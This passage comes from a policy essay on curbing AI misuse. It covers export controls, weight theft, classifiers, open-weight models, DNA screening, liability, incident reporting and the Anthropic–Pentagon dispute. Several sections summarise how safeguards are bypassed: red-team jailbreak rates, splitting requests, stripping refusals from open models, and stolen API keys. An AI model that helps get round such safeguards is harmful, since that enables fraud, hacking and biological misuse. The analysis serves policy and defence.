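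Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, though none was law in early December. One would let Congress block chip sales to China, another would require location tracking for advanced chips, and the third would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making machines. Huang objects that shutting Nvidia out gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that export controls in general encourage substitutes, so they give the country imposing them a temporary advantage that it has to use well.

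Few criminals need large numbers of chips, since they use models that others have trained, so export controls on chips affect them indirectly. Several of the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's, come from Chinese companies, and controls that slow those companies also delay the models that criminals can download.

### Guarding and testing the model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without its developer's controls. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that companies could not yet keep out the most capable state hackers.

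In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law require large developers to protect model weights against insiders as well as hackers, test their defences regularly and report the results to the government. There is no public evidence that these measures would stop a top intelligence service.

A developer's security may stop criminals. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-speaking group that used to steal from hotel-booking companies and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it failed in more than a dozen attempts to get it. But the group did steal keys to several developers' models from a smaller AI company, so a developer's security depends partly on its customers and suppliers.

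Testing before release prevents harm only if a bad result changes what the developer does. A company that tests its own product has a reason to read the results generously, so Anthropic's framework would require an independent evaluator to examine the most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic warns that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Anthropic also acknowledges that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

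### Refusals and classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. In an automated test, attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded 86 percent of the time without classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. With classifiers, the system refused only slightly more ordinary requests but needed about 24 percent more computing power. When Anthropic invited the public to try to beat the system, four people got through all eight levels within a week.

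AISI, the British government's testing body, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers got round the safeguards of every system they examined, but that doing so is becoming harder. Getting round the safeguards against biological misuse took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of expert work will put off a casual user, but not a well-funded one.

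Results in real cases are mixed too. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, safeguards blocked many requests but were less consistent when users split up the work. In the Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants in order to draw security forces against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, so the refusal may have protected those people without stopping the propaganda. Safeguards also work only when they are switched on, and Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for its contractors' traffic for 11 months.

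### Identity checks, restricted release and bans

A developer can also control who uses a model by checking customers' identities and reserving the most dangerous capabilities for people it has vetted, such as security researchers who need to find flaws before criminals do.

There is some evidence that stricter controls on the strongest models work. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and only one misuse case of any kind, in which someone trained another model on their answers. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and criminals could do most of their work with older models.

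Stolen access undermines identity checks and bans. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and hid the activity among the owners' traffic. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help if the attacker is using the account of someone who passed the check. Banning the account punishes the victim, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

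There is a market for such keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes a study by the security company Bitsight that covered 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Companies that use AI can make this harder by guarding their keys as carefully as their passwords.

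Account monitoring is still worthwhile, because it lets a developer warn victims, share what it learns with the police and improve its safeguards. It works better with outside help, such as the tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner that led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. But banning a user does not disable what they have already made. The surveillance platform in Mali kept working after Anthropic closed its designer's account.

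Some criminals are abandoning hosted models. Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and GLM rose sharply during its study, especially among skilled forum members. These users can run the models on rented servers, and some remove the safety training themselves. Low prices are another attraction. One reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens (word fragments) for GLM, compared with $1.12 from the official service.

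Forum posts measure interest rather than attacks, but the attacks CrowdStrike described in 2026 are consistent with the posts, since the Chinese group Vapor Panda ran its large campaign mainly on DeepSeek. Many criminals evidently still want hosted models, because bypassing existing models' safeguards was still the most popular topic and discussion of it grew by about three quarters.

Suppose that a hosted model's refusals, classifiers, identity checks and monitoring each stop half of malicious users, independently of one another. Only 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, would get past all four. A user who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its refusals avoids all four at once.

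### DNA orders and criminal law

Some measures work regardless of which model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check that the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks can stop attackers who cannot make the DNA themselves.

The evidence so far shows that screening can work but often doesn't. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers as a test, and 36 sent them. American law did not require suppliers to screen orders at the time. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that software could redesign known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The programs' makers then updated them, and the new versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to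 work.

DNA-screening software can improve quickly once someone tests it. The larger weakness is that voluntary screening cannot stop a buyer from looking for the least careful DNA supplier. Anthropic's framework would make screening compulsory for every supplier and for the makers of machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, but a national law would not cover suppliers abroad.

Criminal law already covers most malicious use, because fraud, hacking and murder are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to a man with little technical training who had used chatbots to create ransomware. The same month a British court sent Hugh Nelson to prison for 18 years for offences that included making child abuse images with AI.

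Lawmakers can also ban tools that have almost no legitimate purpose, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention sets its tightest limits on chemicals that are useful mainly as weapons. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. It is too early to say whether the ban works.

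Punishment deters people who expect to be caught. It is much less likely to deter a Russian intelligence officer who will never visit the country he hacks, or a terrorist who expects to die. Arresting someone after they had caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen would be far too late to prevent the deaths.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Supporters of open-weight models value the same lack of control that worries their critics. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can study how it works, small companies can adapt it, and a country does not have to depend on a few American firms that might raise prices or cut it off.

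Supporters also argue that critics often fail to measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could do with closed models and existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues say that marginal risk is the relevant question and report that most studies of misuse had not measured it. An American government review that year reached a similar conclusion and recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

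Critics reply that releasing an open model is permanent and that nobody can monitor it for misuse afterwards, so threat reports like Anthropic's would not exist if everyone used open models. A low marginal risk in 2024 is also weak evidence about the risk from models that can do most of the work of hacking into a company.

Much of the disagreement over open releases is about how soon somebody else would release an equally capable model. Withholding a model does almost nothing for security and gives up its benefits if a comparable one is already available, but the first release at a given level of capability matters a great deal. One government cannot control availability alone, because a ban on open releases by American companies would leave people free to download Chinese models.

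A possible compromise is to release models that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts about biological threats from a model's training data. This hardly affected the model's other abilities, and the model still knew little about these threats after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But it could use dangerous information that a user gave it, and the test used only a small model. The method would also be harder to apply to hacking, which relies on programming knowledge that honest users also want.

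### What restriction buys

Access control policies keep dangerous capabilities from likely misusers, but they work only until those capabilities become freely available. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on a general index of AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, and by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tasks. These are averages, so the gap for a particular skill could be longer or shorter.

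A delay of four to seven months gives defenders time to do a good deal in some fields and little in others. A company that needs 30 days to install a security update has time to install several in a row. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took almost eleven months, so even a seven-month delay would have ended about four months before it was ready. Replacing old control systems in a power grid takes years. The delay starts again with each new capability, but the months don't add up. The delay helps only if defenders use it, which is a reason to give security teams early access to a strong model instead of withholding it from everyone.

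Few people who want to kill on a large scale have the skill to do it. Supporters of access control argue that society should not give them that skill, and that a single success could be too terrible to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI chips with fissile material, take this view. Supporters value even a short delay, because a plotter who has to wait or search for help may give up or get caught.

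Those who prefer resilience expect capabilities to spread and want to make society harder to harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls and concentrate power in a few companies, and that one leak could defeat the effort. They would put defences where attacks arrive. A request for a model to write an email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see who sent it and to how many people. Horowitz and Kahn add that controlling a small group of companies would no longer be possible if open models slightly behind the best are good enough for most illicit uses.

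Others want to restrict access so that there is time to build resilience. In a 2025 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner called the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic's framework, which follows similar reasoning, pairs duties for developers with public investment in defence. It says the most important of these investments take years and "cannot be stood up in a crisis". For biology, it recommends stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner indoor air and monitoring that can detect unknown germs. For computing, it proposes lending engineers to water utilities, school districts and hospitals, and enlarging the American cybersecurity agency so that it can handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws, each in under seven days.

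Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a policy that favours controlled access suits its business. The reasoning still holds up well, because restriction can protect people while defences are being built, and those defences are needed once restriction fails some months later. This works poorly for biology, where defences take longest to build. A few months of restriction is not enough time to build a stockpile from nothing, so governments would have to start well before a dangerous model exists. Most of that spending would be useful even if no such model ever came, since respirators and clean air also help against natural epidemics.

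### Liability and duties of care

These measures do little to prevent recklessness. The lawyer who doesn't check a brief and the manager who sets no limits for an AI agent are ordinary customers who would pass any identity check. Measures against careless users have to make it easier to be careful than careless.

Liability does this by making people pay for the harm they cause others. Most countries' courts recognise a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

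B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose again that a check costs $100 and has a 1 percent chance of preventing an error that would cost the user $2,000 and other people $50,000. Under Hand's formula it is negligent to skip the check, because $100 is less than 1 percent of $50,000. But a selfish user will make the check only if he expects to pay enough of the others' loss. If he expects to pay a share *s* of it, he needs

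100 < 0.01 × (2,000 + 50,000*s*)

which means that *s* must be more than 16 percent. Courts therefore do not have to catch every careless user, but they have to catch a fair number and award realistic damages.

Courts have begun to apply ordinary legal principles to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The standard of reasonable care will become clearer as advice spreads. Tam, in *United States*, recommends that businesses restrict what AI systems are permitted to do and keep a way to switch off their autonomous functions. A company that ignores such advice will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

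Developers can be liable too. A new EU directive treats software sold from 9 December 2026 as a product, so an injured consumer can claim for a defect without proving negligence. In the United States, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is also investigating several of them.

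Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and so has less reason to prevent a loss far larger than that. Liability also applies after the harm has occurred, while audits and incident reports are supposed to reveal carelessness earlier.

### Audits and incident reports

Audits check whether companies do what they say, and regulators can learn from incident reports what went wrong, ideally before it happens elsewhere. Aviation offers a good precedent for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Their reports have helped to correct confusing procedures and equipment.

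AI companies' reports have been less informative. EU rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

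Definitions of a reportable incident can also exclude serious events. California's law and Anthropic's framework both count a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They also cover some other events, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. But the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a hacking test, so it would not clearly qualify. A definition that included serious break-ins would produce more warnings before anyone died.

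### The rules in December 2026

| | Status | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test and monitor the most capable models, report serious incidents | Outside experts, and the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | No audit required |
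| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, a team to check them, a board committee to review audits | Auditor hired by the company |

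The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far it has mostly requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August and further ones to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. In an open letter, campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

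California's law is milder, partly because the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. That bill would have required yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and would have linked fines to the cost of training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the present law caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion.

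Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state checks their claims. The approach depends on those checks, and Ziosi says California still needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports. Illinois has gone further with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in the United States to require outside audits. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but that helps little if the framework is weak.

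The White House accord covers six companies and has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These steps are useful if the companies take them, but a company under pressure from a rival can drop a voluntary promise when it matters most.

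Congress has not passed a law that replaces the states' rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that states could keep stricter laws.

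## Measures against misuse by governments

Audits, fines and lawsuits work only if a government is willing to enforce them. A government that misuses AI also employs the police, writes the rules and can classify the evidence. Limits on it have to come from people and institutions it does not fully control, such as judges, legislators, other governments and the companies that supply it.

### Domestic law

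The European Union's AI Act has forbidden certain practices since 2 February 2025. The bans that matter most for oppressive use cover:

- scoring people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
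- using faces or other biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- reading people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement.

Despite the ban, police may use live identification to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

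A much larger gap is that the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It would stop a police force, but not an intelligence service, from sorting a crowd by religion. Other laws might stop the intelligence service, but they vary between countries. Each member state also decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies.

An early test of the Act came in Hungary, where parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, who could then be fined up to about €500. Digital rights groups said that this broke the AI Act, since going to a march is not a serious crime. But the Act forbids only live identification and allows police to search recorded footage under certain conditions, so whether Hungary broke it depended partly on how quickly the police ran their searches. By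 most estimates, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not fine the marchers, probably at least as much because of the size of the crowd as because of the Act.

Courts have stopped particular systems. In February 2020 a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, which combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, because outsiders could not check how it chose people. The ruling did not cover the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was a separate system.

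Other court victories changed the rules for a technology without ending its use. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology. According to the Guardian, British police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match, and a 2024 settlement forbids them to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

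San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them at least five times. None of the searches produced a match, but police can easily get around one city's ban if the next city doesn't have one.

These cases come from countries where judges can rule against the police and expect them to obey, so the same laws would do little where judges lack that power, as in Iran.

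### International rules

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Early signatories included the United States, Britain and the EU. Parties to the treaty promise that their public authorities will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and that people whose rights are violated will have a remedy.

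The treaty does not cover national defence. Members also do not have to apply it when protecting their national security interests, although they must still respect international human rights law. They may apply its principles directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. No court enforces the treaty, and members mainly report to one another. China, Iran and Mali, whose security services appear in Anthropic's threat report, did not take part in the negotiations.

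The Council of Europe's older human rights convention does have a court, but a government can ignore its rulings. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia had left the convention, and nobody could force it to pay him compensation.

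Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1995 they used the same convention to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Few armies thought they needed such lasers, whereas many want autonomous drones.

The international talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. One widely supported proposal would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war and regulate the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, but such votes are not binding. The negotiators had a mandate to report to a review conference in November 2026. As of late 2026, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons.

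Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the governments that object, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine ban, and the trade in landmines shrank greatly. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia announced that they would leave because they might need mines to defend themselves. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably restrain countries that feel safe more than those at war.

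### Export controls on surveillance tools

Governments may be able to keep surveillance tools from another country even when they cannot change its laws. Modern export controls grew out of CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep useful military technology from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's sale, but companies sometimes evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping quieter submarine propellers after describing them falsely to the Japanese authorities.

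CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself which sales to allow. The list originally dealt with military dangers rather than repression. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found European surveillance products in Egypt and Libya. In December 2013 the members added to the list systems for operating spyware and for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale.

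The wording on spyware also seemed to cover the tools and information that security researchers exchange when they repair flaws, so members added exemptions for this work in 2017. The United States did not put its version of the controls into effect until 2022.

EU law has gone further since September 2021. Authorities can require an export licence even for a surveillance product that is not on a control list, if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it.

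Enforcement has been slow, and outsiders have often had to start it. In 2017, researchers found the German spyware FinFisher on a website aimed at the Turkish opposition. Campaigners filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and prosecutors charged four former managers with unlicensed exports in May 2023, after the company had gone bankrupt. Italy withdrew a broad export licence from the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, but only after hackers had published records listing Sudan as a customer.

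Even a working licence system does not prevent misuse if the licensing government approves of the customer. Israel's defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, the spyware made by NSO Group, and several buyers used it against journalists and dissidents. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021. WhatsApp also sued the company, which did not depend on Israel changing its policy, and in 2025 an American judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users.

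Export controls are less suited to AI than to spyware. China, which sells surveillance AI to many autocracies, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The consultant in Mali built his surveillance platform with Claude instead of importing one, so customs officers had little to inspect.

### When a supplier refuses

AI companies usually list forbidden uses in a policy that customers have to accept. These policies can restrain a government that needs the product, but the government may be able to find another supplier. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies continued the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

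In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

The hardest test so far has been Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

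That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

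On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

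### The arguments on each side

The department argues that an elected government should decide how to use lawful tools, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. An army also has to know that its equipment will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital product.

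The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic answered that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, for example, and a model could combine such purchases into a file on almost anyone. Each step might be lawful even if the result was mass surveillance. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people.

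Anthropic also denied wanting a veto over military operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This is the company's best argument, because a government can still pursue a purpose in other ways when a company declines to sell for it. The argument is weaker once an army depends on the product and cannot replace it quickly.

The two limits were also narrow. Claude ranked targets in the American campaign against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The Minab school strike would not have broken Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, because people reviewed and approved the target.

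### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description and could not access or switch off Claude once the department had installed it. She said the department could choose another supplier, but no law allowed it to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

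The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took the opposite view of the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which it decided by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in this case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

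The difference in wording explains only part of the conflict. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They also disagreed about the danger. The majority feared that Anthropic could train its limits into a later version, and that a defence system might then fail when needed. Lin noted that the department tests each new version before using it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Tests may miss hidden behaviour, but that is a reason to test every supplier's models, not to single out a supplier that stated its limits openly.

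Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. If the ruling stands, it could discourage other companies from setting similar limits.

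On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans.

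Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public and delayed the department, but the department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Refusal would be more effective if several leading companies held to the same limits, though a government could still try to compel them or build its own models. In China, where the law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, a company would have much less protection if it refused.

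### The danger of concentrating control

Measures that keep AI from criminals tend to leave it with governments and a few large companies. Chip controls favour the countries that control the chip supply. Restricted release reserves the strongest models for approved customers, who may include security services. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave some government partners access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using the model, even though another part of the government had just called Anthropic a security risk.

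If these holders abuse their advantage, the people they harm may have no comparable tools to expose or resist them. A policy that reduces malicious use could therefore make oppressive use worse, or even help someone seize power.

One safeguard is oversight by courts, legislatures and independent inspectors, which can uncover abuses. In 2023 the American government released a surveillance court ruling that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times. These included searches for people arrested at protests and donors to a political campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and searches for Americans fell sharply. But the public learned of the abuse years after much of it had happened.

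Oversight of AI would need detailed records of what officials ask models to do. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so threat reports like those on China and Iran could not reveal misuse of Claude on these American systems. Inspectors with security clearance would have to check the records instead. They could use AI to examine far more records than staff can read, but they would need the legal power to obtain them and enough independence to publish their findings.

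Another measure is to divide control, so that no single person or body can use the most dangerous systems alone. Suppose three bodies must approve each use, and each wrongly approves 10 percent of abusive requests. If they judge independently, all three will approve only 0.1³, or one in a thousand, of the abusive requests. But if each also wrongly refuses 10 percent of legitimate requests, 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, of those will be refused. The protection also disappears if one leader appoints all three bodies and they follow that leader's wishes. Dividing AI between rival companies avoids some of the delays of joint approval, but competition gives them a reason to skip safety checks.

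Supporters of open-weight models prefer wider access, which lets journalists and opposition parties use strong models without permission from a government or a company. But it also lets criminals and repressive governments use the same models.

The conflict between keeping dangerous abilities from individuals and limiting the power of governments is less severe for some abilities than for others. Designing a pathogen is among the most important abilities to keep from individuals, but a government does not need it to repress its citizens. Reading messages, translating and compiling files are far more useful for repression, and open-weight models can already do these things. Developers could therefore restrict dangerous biological help without giving governments much more power over their citizens. Hacking is a harder case because criminals, security services and defenders all want the same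 ability. A developer that gives a strong hacking model to government agencies before its public release could also give early access to the people who protect newspapers and human rights groups from those agencies.
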